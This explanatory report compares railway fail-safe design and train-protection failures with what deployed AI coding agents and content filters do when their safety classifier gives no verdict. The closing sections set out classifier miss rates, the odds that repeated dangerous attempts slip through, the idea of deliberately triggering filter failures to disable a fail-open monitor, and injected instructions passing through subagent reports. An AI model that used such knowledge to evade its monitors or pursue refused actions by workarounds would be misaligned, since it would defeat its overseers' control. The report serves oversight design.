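The driver of a train from Basingstoke saw the signal immediately ahead change to red and stopped to report the fault to the signalman by telephone, as drivers were supposed to do. This left the train standing in the first section, where the same fault prevented WF138 from protecting it. The next train, from Poole, passed WF138 at a proceed aspect and came around a bend too close to the standing train to stop.

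Hidden found that the relays did not contribute to the accident, although their design dated from early in the twentieth century. They had glass sides so that staff could watch the contacts move. Anyone looking at the first relay while the Basingstoke train stood in its section would have seen it in the correct position.

Twenty-one years earlier, Hadaway had named cables between the relay room and the track as a "most likely position" for circuits to touch. He thought heavily insulated wires on visible hooks avoided the danger inside the relay room. He was describing London Transport, where the insulation may well have been sound. But at Clapham the fault was in the relay room, on a wire that was no longer supposed to be in use.

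### A missing train in Washington

Electronics can produce a false feed without any misplaced wire. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metro train hit the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB, blamed the track circuit equipment. Its *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes how a transmitter sent an audio-frequency signal along the rails to a receiver. A fault called parasitic oscillation made the electronics generate a second, similar signal. This signal bypassed the rails, according to an NTSB statement published in IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Finds Design Anomaly Leading to Signal Failure in DC Metro Crash*. The receiver therefore got a signal indicating that the track was empty while a train stood on it.

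The Metro controlled its trains by sending speed commands through the rails, but only to sections that its equipment detected as occupied. The undetected train received no commands, so its displayed speed limit fell to 0 mph, as the designers intended, and it stopped. The operator assumed that the train was too close to the one ahead and waited for the commands to return.

The train behind was running automatically. Recorded data show that its speed command dropped from 55 mph to 0, then returned to 55 mph after 39 seconds. The crash cut the electricity to the track 48 seconds after that. The operator had pressed the emergency brake button but did not survive. A default that depends on detection can stop the wrong train when detection fails. Here the restrictive default worked as designed on the train in front, and left it standing where the following train could hit it.

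Software at the control centre looked for this kind of fault and raised an alarm if a track circuit stopped reporting a train where neighbouring circuits showed there should be one. But these "failed vacant" alarms came about 3,000 times a week, along with about 5,000 "failed occupied" alarms, and roughly 100 of the system's 3,000 track circuits produced most of them. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it.

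Those counts don't measure how often trains disappeared, because a circuit that flickered between occupied and vacant with no train nearby could set off a series of both alarms. The flickering made real losses of detection harder to spot among thousands of harmless reports. The NTSB concluded that managers had given such malfunctions a low priority, and that this probably influenced how controllers and technicians responded.

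An earlier warning came in 2005, when a track circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains and two collisions nearly followed. Investigators later found the same oscillation in that circuit's equipment, and archived data showed the problem as far back as 1988, the earliest year available. After the Rosslyn incident, the Metro developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed knew about it. Crews had recently worked on the circuit near Fort Totten, and the test would have shown that it was failing to detect trains.

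### How engineers guard against false greens

A surge of current can weld a relay's metal contacts together, so that they stay closed when they should open. To prevent this, British engineers usually made one contact of carbon, which does not weld, and the other of silver. UIC reports that contacts become unweldable at about 5% carbon, though it repeats an older recommendation of at least 15% or 40%, depending on the manufacturing method.

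Many continental railways instead use relays whose contacts may weld, and check each time that the relay has dropped, which is called proving. A mechanical link prevents the front and back contacts from ever being closed together, so a closed back contact is evidence that the front contacts are open. The designer includes that back contact in the next circuit to operate, so if the relay sticks, that circuit gets no current and the signal stays at red. Lamp proving applies the same idea to a bulb. Proving typically needs 20% to 50% more contacts, but allows smaller relays.

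In the 1967 discussion, G. D. Miller argued that the continental method deserved a trial in Britain. He had heard that about 13,000 such relays had gone into service since 1964 with no recorded failures. This was encouraging, but even if every relay had worked for three full years, the result would be consistent with a true rate of about one failure a year among 13,000 relays.

Carbon contacts and proving deal with a relay that sticks, but not with stray current that flows around the relay's contacts, as it did at Clapham. Engineers guard against this by double cutting, which means putting contacts in both the feed and return wires of a circuit. If a stray feed bypasses the contact in one wire, the contact in the other still breaks the circuit. If the first track relay at Clapham had also had a contact in the return wire, the loose wire alone should not have been able to keep the signal from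 turning red.

London Transport went further on the Victoria line, where trains would drive themselves and nobody would be watching for odd signals. Hadaway described pairs of relays, with one relay's contacts in the feed and the other's in the return. If one relay stuck, the other still opened the circuit, and an alarm sounded in the control room. J. F. H. Tyler asked whether improving the relay would be better than using two. Hadaway replied that two would be safer than any single relay, and that the pair cost no more than the old relay it replaced.

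A second relay also gives better protection than a second contact, according to UIC's analysis. An extra contact in a circuit does almost nothing to prevent a false release if the relay it controls can stick, because a stuck relay stays up whatever the contacts do. The risk falls sharply if two relays, each with its own circuit, must both pick up before the green lamp lights. Such duplication causes more right-side failures, since every additional contact can fail to close. Connecting the two relays' contacts in parallel would instead cause fewer delays and more false greens.

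Other defences turn a false feed into a failure that the circuit can handle. In the older Underground cables, an earthed lead sheath surrounded each pair of wires. If the feed wire touched the sheath or the return wire, a fuse blew and cut off the circuit's supply. Hadaway liked the resulting delay because it made staff find the fault before a second one occurred. At the meeting, J. P. Coley pointed out that the protection depended on a sheath connection that was not continuously checked, and Cardani doubted that anyone could predict when a fuse would blow. Hadaway could only answer that the connection was heavy and permanently fixed, and that the chosen fuse sizes had worked reasonably well.

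Bruce described a method that needs no fuse. When the controlling relay drops, its back contacts connect the two ends of the next relay's coil. Any stray current then has an easy path around the coil and is unlikely to lift the armature. If the supply also passes through a small transformer that can power only one relay, a false operation would require two stray connections of opposite polarity.

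The Victoria line designers also had to consider stray current that crossed the insulation inside a long cable. Hadaway calculated that, with certain combinations of faults, a cable of more than 1,000 yards could pass enough current to operate a relay. The designers added a capacitor to divert some of this current. It had four terminals instead of two, with the circuit running through them, so that a capacitor that came loose would disconnect the relay.

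### Three kinds of fail-safety

The European standard EN 50129 sorts these methods into three kinds. Inherent fail-safety means that a single item, such as a heavy relay with carbon contacts, performs the safety function and none of its credible failures is dangerous. Composite fail-safety needs at least two independent items, and the system permits a movement only when enough of them agree. The Victoria line's paired relays work in roughly this way. Reactive fail-safety allows one item to have dangerous failures, as long as something detects each of them and forces a safe state quickly enough to prevent harm. Proving is similar, because it catches the stuck relay before the next step.

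Each kind depends on an assumption that can be wrong. Inherent fail-safety assumes that engineers have identified every credible way an item can fail, and a failure they miss may be dangerous. In Washington, the track circuit was supposed to indicate a train whenever it failed, but the NTSB found that the manufacturer had provided no maintenance plan to detect spurious signals as the equipment aged. Equipment that relies on gravity has fewer credible failures to list than electronics, but at Abbots Ripton the list still needed to include ice.

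Reactive and composite designs also need a limit on how long a fault can remain hidden. A German rule that UIC quotes sets this limit at 1/(1000 × a), where a is the combined failure rate of the units whose joint failure would be dangerous. Two relays that each fail once in a million hours have a combined rate of two failures per million hours, so staff or equipment must detect a fault within 500 hours, or about three weeks. This keeps the chance of a second failure in that time below about one in 1,000.

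Composite fail-safety also depends on the items being independent. For one arrangement of duplicated contacts in relays that cannot stick, UIC's method puts the chance of false operation at one in 10^18 per day. At that rate, the circuit would be expected to fail once in about 200,000 times the age of the universe. The figure comes from multiplying two small probabilities, which is valid only if no single cause can produce both faults. It also leaves out wiring mistakes by installers, which are much more common.

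For this reason, many of the recommendations made after the Clapham accident concerned work practices rather than circuits. Hidden recommended that technicians cut back, insulate and secure every redundant wire, and that someone other than the installer count the wires on each terminal and check the number against the diagram. He also wanted British Rail to limit overtime, tell drivers what happened about the faults they reported, and classify every wrong-side failure by its potential for danger. British Rail would report the most serious failures to the Railway Inspectorate even if nobody had been hurt.

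These precautions work only if people keep taking them. In August 2017 a passenger train leaving London Waterloo hit a stationary engineering train after points had been left in the wrong position. RAIB's *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018) found that someone had added wiring without the safeguards that the testing standards required, and that the wiring was still in place when the line reopened. RAIB saw similarities with Clapham and was concerned that the industry was forgetting some of the lessons from that accident.

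## What do railways do when the equipment supervising the driver fails?

Signals protect a train only if the driver obeys them, so railways add equipment that brakes the train when the driver makes a mistake. If that equipment fails, the signals still work and a competent driver can carry on as before, but the train has lost its protection against the driver's mistakes. An AI agent whose monitor has crashed is in much the same position, since it can still issue commands, most of which may be harmless. A crashed monitor is therefore more like failed supervision equipment than like a dark signal, which deprives the driver of information needed for the journey.

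The trainstop, with its spring-raised arm, is the simplest equipment of this kind. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) acts earlier, using magnets between the rails shortly before a signal. A bell rings in the cab if the signal is green. If the signal is more restrictive, a horn sounds, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within a few seconds. The magnets are fail-safe because a permanent magnet sets off the horn and an electromagnet needs current to cancel it. But a driver who presses the button out of habit keeps full control of the train and can run past a yellow signal and then a red one.

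The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which Britain installed widely in the early 2000s, closes part of this gap. It brakes a train that passes a protected red signal or approaches one too fast, even if the driver has acknowledged the warning. In more elaborate systems, an onboard computer continually compares the train's speed with a calculated limit.

### The Southall collision

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train from Swansea to London Paddington was approaching Southall, in west London, on a line where it could run at 125 mph. A freight train of empty wagons was crossing its path to reach a yard. The signals showed the usual sequence of two yellow lights, then one yellow, then red. The driver did not respond to either yellow signal and braked only on seeing the red, too late to avoid hitting the freight train. The collision killed seven people and injured 139.

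The passenger train carried two systems that could have helped. Staff had isolated the AWS in the leading cab after a fault, so it could not sound a warning or apply the brakes. The driver therefore heard no horn at the yellow signals and no bell at the green ones before them. The train also had automatic train protection, a more capable system on trial on that line. It would have braked the train before the red signal, but nobody had switched it on.

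The rules did not impose a lower speed limit on the train when its AWS was isolated. In effect the system failed open, leaving only the driver's attention as a fallback, even though AWS was meant to guard against lapses in that attention.

Staff could easily have underestimated how much protection they had lost. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driver overlooks one caution signal in 10,000 and the horn corrects 95% of these lapses. A lapse then goes uncorrected at one caution signal in 200,000 with AWS working, and at one in 10,000 with AWS isolated. That is 20 times as often, but still so rare that a railway could run many trains with isolated equipment and see nothing go wrong, so a safe arrival would be weak evidence that the practice was safe.

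Professor John Uff's public inquiry, which reported in 2000, found failings beyond the driver's mistake. It criticised the train company for failing to repair the AWS, for failing to react when staff isolated it, and for its handling of the automatic train protection trial. It also criticised Railtrack, which then ran the track and signalling, for having no rule to stop a high-speed train running normally with its AWS isolated. The inquiry's recommendations covered both the equipment and the arrangements for running without it.

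In March 2000, Lord Macdonald, a British transport minister, told the House of Lords that the Health and Safety Commission was drawing up an action plan with the industry for Uff's recommendations (Hansard, 2000). He also thought that Uff's report and others on Railtrack showed the need for stronger safety regulation.

### Reporting the failure

In Britain today, a driver who believes that a required safety system is defective must tell the signaller immediately. MTREL, the company that then ran London's Elizabeth line, issued the notice *Contacting the Signaller* (2024) because several drivers had recently failed to report defective AWS and TPWS at once. The notice explains that, after a report, the signaller may have to apply conditions to the train's route and signals, and the train may face a speed restriction once it has permission to continue.

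The instructions are in RSSB's rule book module *Preparation and movement of trains* (2025). Its current issue took effect in December 2025 and changed the AWS section. A companion standard, RSSB's *Defective On-Train Equipment* (2025), helps train companies prepare contingency plans and alternative controls. This preparation matters because a driver dealing with a new fault on a train full of passengers is badly placed to work out a safe way to continue.

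An immediate report lets the signaller compensate in ways the driver cannot. If the signaller at Southall had known that the passenger train had no working AWS, he or she could have held the freight train until the passenger train had passed. This would have delayed the freight train by a few minutes and kept it out of the passenger train's path. The signaller normally has no other way of finding out, because a train with isolated equipment looks the same from the signal box as any other.

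People can also disable the equipment deliberately. On 7 March 2015 a steam-hauled passenger train passed a red signal at Wootton Bassett Junction in Wiltshire, but did not hit anything. The crew of the locomotive, Tangmere, had earlier isolated the AWS to get around an automatic brake application, which also prevented TPWS from braking the train at the red signal. The driver had missed the preceding signal because of activity in the cab and possibly a higher workload than normal. A badly positioned sign for a temporary speed restriction may also have led him to misunderstand an AWS warning.

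TPWS should have been a second barrier at Wootton Bassett, but a single action by the crew disabled both systems, so they lacked the independence that composite fail-safety requires. The crew's motive also matters, because people have a reason to switch off a protective system that is inconvenient when it works. The rules for a failed system must therefore also cover one that somebody has deliberately isolated.

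In New South Wales, RailSafe's *NTR 410 Defective equipment* requires a driver who is alone in the cab to stop and tell the signaller if the driver safety systems fail completely. The operator must put a second qualified worker in the cab before the train continues. The train may go only as far as the first suitable place where staff can rearrange its vehicles or take it out of service, and signallers must monitor it on the way.

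A second worker can call out a signal that the driver has missed, which is roughly what the failed equipment did, but only if that worker is watching the line. Tangmere's driver was not alone in the cab, and activity there contributed to the missed signal. A person assigned to keep lookout should do better than one who just happens to be there, but is still weaker protection than equipment that can apply the brakes.

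### Continuing without positive train control

American railroads supervise drivers with positive train control (PTC), which combines on-board computers, radio and equipment beside the track. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024), PTC governs nearly 59,000 route miles. The law has generally required it on designated main lines since 31 December 2020.

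PTC must enforce permanent and temporary speed limits (Federal Railroad Administration, 2022). It must also stop a train before a protected work zone unless the train has verified permission to enter. If the position of a main-line switch is unknown, PTC must hold the train to restricted speed, just as if the switch were wrongly set. This response is more restrictive than the response to losing PTC itself.

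eCFR's *PTC system use and failures*, the federal regulation as it stood on 8 July 2026, lets a train continue if PTC fails or somebody cuts it out after the train has left its first terminal. The maximum speed depends on the signalling that remains and on the cargo. Cab signals repeat the block signals' information inside the locomotive.

| Equipment still in use | Type of train | Maximum speed |
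|---|---|---|
| No block signals | Carrying material that is poisonous to inhale | 30 mph |
| No block signals | Any other | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Freight carrying material that is poisonous to inhale | 40 mph |
| Block signals | Other freight | 49 mph |
| Block signals | Passenger | 59 mph |
| Cab signals with automatic train control | Any | 79 mph |

American railroads already knew the limits of 59, 49 and 79 mph from older federal rules. Those rules required a line to have block signals before passenger trains could run at 60 mph or freight trains at 50, and some form of train stop, train control or cab signals before any train could run at 80. A passenger train that loses PTC on a line with block signals must keep to a speed that the older rules allowed on lines without them. The limits are lower for poisonous cargo because a tank of chlorine makes a collision much worse, though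 it doesn't make the driver more likely to miss a signal.

Slowing down gives a driver who has missed a warning a better chance of recovering. Suppose the driver overlooks a yellow signal and starts braking only 500 metres before the red. At a steady 0.7 metres per second squared, the rate used earlier, a passenger train travelling at 59 mph stops in about 497 metres, just short of the signal. From 79 mph it reaches the red at about 52 mph, and from Southall's 125 mph limit at about 110 mph. These figures exclude the driver's reaction time, each second of which would add another 26 metres at 59 mph and carry the train past the signal.

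A lower speed limit makes a collision less violent, but it does not stop a train whose driver misses a red signal. Heavy freight trains also brake more gradually than passenger trains, so 49 mph leaves them less room for error. Reduced speed only partly replaces supervision, and the regulation does not rely on it alone.

On some lines, PTC is the only means of sending crews their mandatory directives, the instructions that tell them where they may go. If PTC fails there, the crew loses these instructions as well as its supervision. As soon as it safely can, the railroad must establish an "absolute block" ahead of the train, a stretch of line that other trains may not enter. Until then, the train may not exceed restricted speed.

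The crew must report every such failure to a designated officer of the railroad whose track the train is on, as soon as it is safe and practicable to do so. If the fault is in the train's equipment, the train may go only as far as the next place ahead designated for repairing or exchanging that equipment. Without this limit, a train could run in its reduced mode for weeks while the railroad put off the repair. A railroad may propose a different procedure, but the Federal Railroad Administration can approve it only if it has similar requirements and is at least as safe.

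These conditions limit the risk of each journey without PTC. The total risk also depends on how many such journeys a railroad runs, and one with frequent failures could obey every speed limit while running much of its traffic unsupervised. The duty to find the cause and repair the component "without undue delay" is meant to prevent this, although the phrase does not specify how much delay is acceptable.

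The regulation deals less well with a system that fails before departure. For a transitional period, it let a train leave under the same speed limits if PTC would not start at the terminal. Railroads could also switch PTC off temporarily for repairs or maintenance if they had approved operating rules for the outage. They had to make reasonable efforts to choose the least risky time and give seven days' notice if the outage was planned. These exceptions expired 24 months after the deadline for installing PTC, by the end of 2022.

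In October 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed new rules because the existing ones did not adequately cover temporary outages, including some start-up failures and outages for repairs and upgrades. The July 2026 text of the regulation still contained exceptions that had expired, and it included no replacements for them.

Rules can reasonably be stricter at a terminal than on the open line, because the train is already standing in a safe place, passengers may be able to change to another train, and technicians may be nearby. Letting the faulty train leave creates an avoidable risk. But planned maintenance can remove supervision from a whole line at once, rather than from a single train. If the rules don't allow for this in a practical way, railroads may be tempted to put off the maintenance that PTC needs.

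### Forty seconds without a message

The European Train Control System (ETCS) has to handle the loss of messages from a supervisor that may still be working perfectly. In Level 2, its radio-based form, a control centre called the radio block centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to travel as far as a stated point. The on-board computer calculates how fast the train can be going at each place and still stop by that point, and it applies the brakes if the driver exceeds that speed.

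When the radio link fails, the computer still has the last authority and keeps enforcing it. But the centre can no longer shorten that authority if, for example, someone reports an obstruction. A short silence is probably harmless, since messages can be delayed or lost. The longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that something has happened that the train should respond to.

The system therefore has a timer, T_NVCONTACT. NV stands for "national value", because each country's railway chooses the setting. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, an entry in the European register of railway infrastructure, defines it as the longest time a train can go without a safe message from the centre before it reacts. A second setting, M_NVCONTACT, determines how the train reacts.

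*Degraded situations (DEG)*, a handbook for drivers that the same agency published under its older name, the European Railway Agency, gives three possible reactions to lost radio contact: a train trip, a service brake application, or no reaction. A trip is an emergency stop, after which the driver must follow a special procedure before restarting. The service brake is the one used in ordinary running, and the computer releases it when the train stops or when a new, consistent message arrives. These reactions don't apply in a "radio hole", a stretch of line where the railway has sent the train advance notice that there will be no contact.

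In Germany, the timer was 40 seconds and the reaction was the service brake, according to DB Netz's *Übersicht der nationalen Werte für ETCS* (2022), a letter from the company that then ran most of the country's tracks. The 40 seconds run from when the centre created the last message the train received. If that message took 15 seconds to arrive, the train has 25 seconds left. This prevents the train from treating a queue of old messages as a live connection.

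The timeline below applies these settings to a train at 200 km/h, or about 55.6 metres per second. It assumes steady braking at 0.7 metres per second squared and an authority that extends well beyond the stopping point.

| Time since the last message was created | Distance travelled | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 km | 200 km/h | The centre creates the last message that reaches the train |
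| 40 seconds | 2.2 km | 200 km/h | The timer runs out and the service brake comes on |
| 60 seconds | 3.2 km | 150 km/h | A new message at this point would release the brake |
| 119 seconds | 4.4 km | 0 km/h | With no new message, the train comes to a stop |

The train travels about as far before the timer runs out as it does while braking. A 10-second timer would reduce the total distance to about 2.8 km, but every interruption longer than 10 seconds would trigger the brakes. The railway must weigh those unnecessary brake applications against the extra distance a train can travel on old information.

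The choice between a trip and the service brake involves a similar compromise. If contact returns after 60 seconds, the German train can continue from 150 km/h, whereas a tripped train would still have to stop completely and go through the restart procedure. The service brake seems better for interruptions that usually end by themselves, while a trip is easier to justify if the railway expects lost contact to mean a serious fault.

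Choosing no reaction still limits the risk, because the last authority has an end. Suppose the same train has only 3 km of authority left when contact fails. It needs 2.2 km to stop, so the computer must start braking after about 0.8 km, or 14 seconds, well before a 40-second timer runs out. Even with no reaction to the lost contact, the train cannot run past the end of its authority. The remaining danger is a hazard that arises within that distance after the last message. An authority can also have its own timer, and software can use permissions that expire in much the same way.

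Once the train has stopped without a new authority, the computer shortens the old one to the train's current position. The driver needs the signaller's permission to go further and then uses an override to keep the computer from tripping the train. On Germany's Level 2 lines, the override suppresses a trip for at most 400 metres or 255 seconds. At its maximum speed of 40 km/h, the train covers 400 metres in 36 seconds, so it normally reaches the distance limit first.

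The train can then continue in "staff responsible" mode, in which the driver has to check that the line is clear. The speed limit is again 40 km/h, or 20 km/h in some situations at the start of a journey. At 40 km/h, the train can stop in about 88 metres. Germany sets no limit on how far a train can run in this mode, whereas under the American regulation a train with a defective on-board system may go no further than the next repair point.

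ETCS does not stop the train for every fault. Trains read transponders between the rails, called balises, and missing an expected one can trigger the brakes. But if the train correctly reads a duplicate of the missed balise in the same group, the computer can carry on without reporting an error. The equipment that measures distance has two thresholds. Passing the first displays "Odometer impaired", and passing the second puts the system into its failure mode. The warning stays on until the train has covered a set distance with its measurements continuously within the required accuracy.

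Some trains also have automatic driving. If it fails, the human driver takes over and ETCS returns to its ordinary supervision, so the train is still protected against driving errors.

Like a dark signal, the cab display can leave the driver to notice that something is missing. It shows one symbol when the radio connection is up and another when the connection has been lost or could not be set up, but no symbol when there is simply no connection. The timer is valuable partly because it does not depend on the driver noticing the missing symbol.

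### Why the rules seldom end with a stop

A train left standing after its supervision equipment fails is safe from its own driver's mistakes, but it blocks the line and strands its passengers. Railways therefore accept some risk to move the train and try to replace part of the missing protection. They can lower its speed, add a lookout, keep other trains out of its way, or limit how far it goes before repair.

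Keeping the line clear is probably the most effective of these against a collision with another train, because it works even if the driver misses every signal. It also takes the most capacity from other traffic. A lower speed is easier to apply, but it still relies on the driver noticing the danger in time. Neither protects against everything that supervision covers. An absolute block without a speed limit, for instance, would still let a driver take a curve too fast.

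Whether the train must stop first depends largely on what information the driver still has. An American driver who loses PTC on a line with block signals can still read those signals, so the train may continue at a moderate speed. On an ETCS line without lineside signals, a driver whose authority has run out must wait for the signaller's permission. New South Wales requires a stop even when the signals still work, because a driver who is alone has nobody to notice a missed signal.

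## What do deployed AI systems do when their classifier gives no verdict?

AI products differ in what they do when the software that checks them fails. Microsoft's content filter fails open, so the model's reply goes out unchecked. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, hold back the action that needed checking but continue with work that doesn't, much as an American train that has lost PTC may continue at a lower speed. The companies change these products often, so the dates below matter.

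### Microsoft's filter lets the reply through

Companies that use models on Microsoft's Azure cloud write their own software to send requests and display the replies. A content filter checks both. Its classifiers, among other things, rate text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a scale from safe to high. If the filter rejects a request, the company's software receives an error (HTTP code 400) and no reply. If it rejects the reply, the software receives a marker that explains why text is missing.

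According to Microsoft's documentation as of 17 November 2025, if the filter is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response has HTTP code 200 (success), and the model's text is in its usual place. A separate field, content_filter_result, contains an error with the message "The contents are not filtered".

Nobody sees this message unless a programmer has written code to look for it. A simple homework helper for schoolchildren, for example, might check for code 200 and display the text from the response. It would do the same during a filter outage, and the child could not tell that the filter had not run. The developer may not know either, because the missing check causes no trouble in ordinary testing.

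A developer can make the homework helper fail closed by having its software check the error field before displaying anything. If there is an error, the software can withhold the text, try again or use a second filter. This is harder if the software displays the reply as the model generates it, because the child may have read half of it before the software detects that the filter did not run.

Failing open is easier to defend for a chatbot than for an agent. Most replies are harmless, and many customers would presumably prefer a few minutes of unfiltered answers to none. But if software executes commands in the reply, a filter outage could do more damage. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch off filtering for the OpenAI models it hosts, yet an outage removes the filter without anybody's approval. Microsoft also monitors its OpenAI service for abuse, which could reveal misuse later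 but would not stop an unfiltered reply from reaching a child.

### What reaches Claude Code's classifier

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces the user's approval, is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. According to Anthropic's page on permission modes, as it stood on 24 November 2026, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies any rules that the user or their company has written, which can allow the action, deny it or require a prompt. It then approves reads and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

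Each step has exceptions. Edits to files that hold the project's version history or the agent's own settings go to the classifier even if a rule allows them. Claude Code asks the user, if one is present, the first time the agent tries to read a file outside its working folders.

This order determines what an outage stops. Deny rules work without the classifier, so they still protect the user when it is down or gives a wrong verdict. Allow rules keep working too, but when auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends the broadest ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier. It keeps narrow ones, such as a rule that allows the command "npm test".

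Even a narrow allow rule can permit a lot. The command "npm test" runs the project's test files, which the agent can usually edit without review, so during an outage the agent could still write code and run it. The reduced mode therefore allows more than read-only access. Anthropic's configuration guide of October 2026 describes a setting for users who find this too loose. It suspends every allow rule for shell commands and sends those commands to the classifier. Because the classifier then checks more of the agent's actions, an outage also blocks more of them.

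### When the verdict is missing

Claude Code can get a verdict by sending a separate request to a classifier model (Claude Sonnet 5 by default) or by having the server review actions as part of the request that runs the agent. Anthropic has been extending the second method to more kinds of session.

A separate classifier can go down while the agent's own model keeps working. Server review makes this less likely because both depend on the same request, so a complete server failure also stops the agent, and there are no new actions to check. Partial failures are still possible. Claude Code denies the action if the response breaks off before the verdict arrives, the verdict is unreadable, or the check times out.

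Sometimes the server does not review the session, for example because a company's gateway (a server between its staff and the AI model) strips out the request for review. Claude Code then goes back to sending its own classifier requests. This fallback is better than blocking everything or letting everything run unchecked, because another classifier takes over the review.

According to Anthropic's error guide of 28 November 2026, Claude Code does not run an action if its classifier model is overloaded, slow or unreachable. The agent receives a message explaining why and usually tries again by itself after a few seconds. Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier's reply is unreadable, but a second attempt usually succeeds.

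A separate safety filter may refuse the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying does not help, since the next request would contain the same material. Claude Code therefore tells the agent to continue with other tasks and explains that the action has not been judged unsafe. Before version 2.1.225, the agent received the same message as when the classifier blocked an action.

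An agent needs to know whether the classifier refused a command or gave no verdict. Otherwise it may abandon a good command and look for an alternative, or keep repeating a command that the classifier has judged dangerous.

The content of a conversation can cause this failure, so someone might trigger it deliberately. Doing so would disable the monitor in a system that fails open, whereas in Claude Code it would stall the agent. Claude Code also leaves file contents and web pages out of its classifier requests, which should make such an attack harder for an outsider.

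A conversation can also grow too long for the classifier to read. Claude Code first tries to shorten it. If that fails and a user is present, it asks the user to approve the action, though Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts. If no user is present, the action does not run but the agent continues. Earlier, in May 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs at this point because the conversation could only get longer, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*.

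Claude Code may also receive a verdict that no longer applies. Some users install scripts, called hooks, that change the agent's commands before they run. If a hook changes a command after the server has approved it, Claude Code can deny the changed command as unreviewed. The agent can then resubmit it for review.

A missing verdict is easier to overlook than a refusal. After a refusal, Claude Code shows a notification and adds the action to a list from which the user can approve it. It does neither if the classifier's reply was unreadable or a safety filter refused the request. In an interactive session, a dim line below the command reads "Not run · auto mode's check had no usable answer". Earlier versions showed a red error. The dim line is probably better for an interruption of a few seconds, but after a long outage it may leave the user wondering why the agent skipped part of the job.

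### Repeated refusals and runs with nobody present

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The total resets only when it reaches twenty, and users cannot change either limit.

According to Anthropic, repeated refusals usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. They could also come from an agent that keeps attempting something dangerous. The classifier's miss rate was 11% in the company's test with paid testers. If each dangerous attempt independently had that chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 30% of the time, and at least one of twenty about 90% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier will often refuse similar commands for the same reason. The risk should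 therefore grow more slowly, but it is still a good reason to involve a person before the twentieth attempt.

In an unattended run, such as a scheduled overnight job, there may be nobody to ask. Anthropic's original design ended the process when it reached either limit. Under the November 2026 rules, the refused action does not run, but the agent keeps working.

Server review has a separate limit for missing verdicts. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops the turn (the work the agent does in answer to one message). It may pause between attempts so that a short interruption does not use up all ten. An unattended run ends with an error. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code denied each action immediately and never stopped the turn, however long the fault lasted.

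An unattended agent can therefore continue after any number of refusals but not after ten missing verdicts in a row. This is partly reasonable, because a refusal shows that the classifier is working, whereas ten missing verdicts suggest that further attempts are pointless. But refusals are also stronger evidence that the agent is doing something wrong, and letting it continue relies on the classifier catching every later attempt. The original rule was safer in this respect, although it also ended harmless jobs whenever the classifier was wrong about the company's systems.

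Companies can avoid the problem by running unattended jobs in Claude Code's dontAsk mode, which denies anything that would normally need a prompt and allows only harmless reads and actions that someone has approved in advance. This mode follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of basing access on permission, and it has no classifier that could fail. The drawback is that someone has to predict what the job will need.

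### Unreviewed work from a subagent

Claude Code makes an exception for subagents, agents that the main agent starts to do part of a task. The classifier reviews the assignment before a subagent begins, and the subagent's actions go through the usual order of checks. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its work and report before the main agent reads the report.

If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, the main agent still gets the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. If a separate safety filter refuses the review, the report comes with a security warning. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gave a blunter version of this warning, which described the work as unreviewed and instructed the main agent to treat it as untrusted.

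This exception is easier to justify than running an unchecked command. The subagent has already acted before the last review, so withholding its report would undo nothing and might hide what it had changed. Claude Code delivers the report with a warning even when the classifier has found a problem. The report could contain false information, or instructions that the subagent picked up from a hostile web page. If the main agent follows those instructions, its shell commands generally still have to pass the classifier, but most edits in the working folder do not. The protection depends on the main agent heeding the warning, just as Microsoft's depends on a customer's software reading the error field.

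### How Codex handles refusals and timeouts

OpenAI's Codex relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on what the agent can access. By default, the agent has no network access and can typically work only within the current project, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It needs approval to go beyond these limits. Since April 2026, a mode called Auto-review has let users assign the approval decision to a reviewing agent.

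According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, as it stood on 26 May 2026, Codex responds to a refusal by giving the main agent the reviewer's reasons and telling it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a substantially safer approach or ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. This is stricter than what Claude Code does in an unattended run.

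The user can approve one retry of a refused action. The reviewer considers that approval when it examines the retry, but can refuse again. Such approval would presumably be of little use while the reviewer was down.

Codex reports a timeout separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. The May documentation does not explicitly state that the action stays blocked, but the original code change from March 2026, *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, specifies that the reviewer "fail-closes on timeout, startup failure, malformed output, or any other review error". A flow chart in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* (Vaughan, 2026), an outside account of the feature, also shows a timeout leading to a denial.

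Timeouts could still interfere with the limit on repeated refusals. Any result other than a refusal resets the count of consecutive refusals, but OpenAI's documentation does not specify whether a timeout does. If it does, frequent timeouts could keep the count from reaching three, although the limit of ten in fifty would still apply.

### How much work would continue without the reviewer

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of Codex that gives some idea of what a reviewer outage would stop. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

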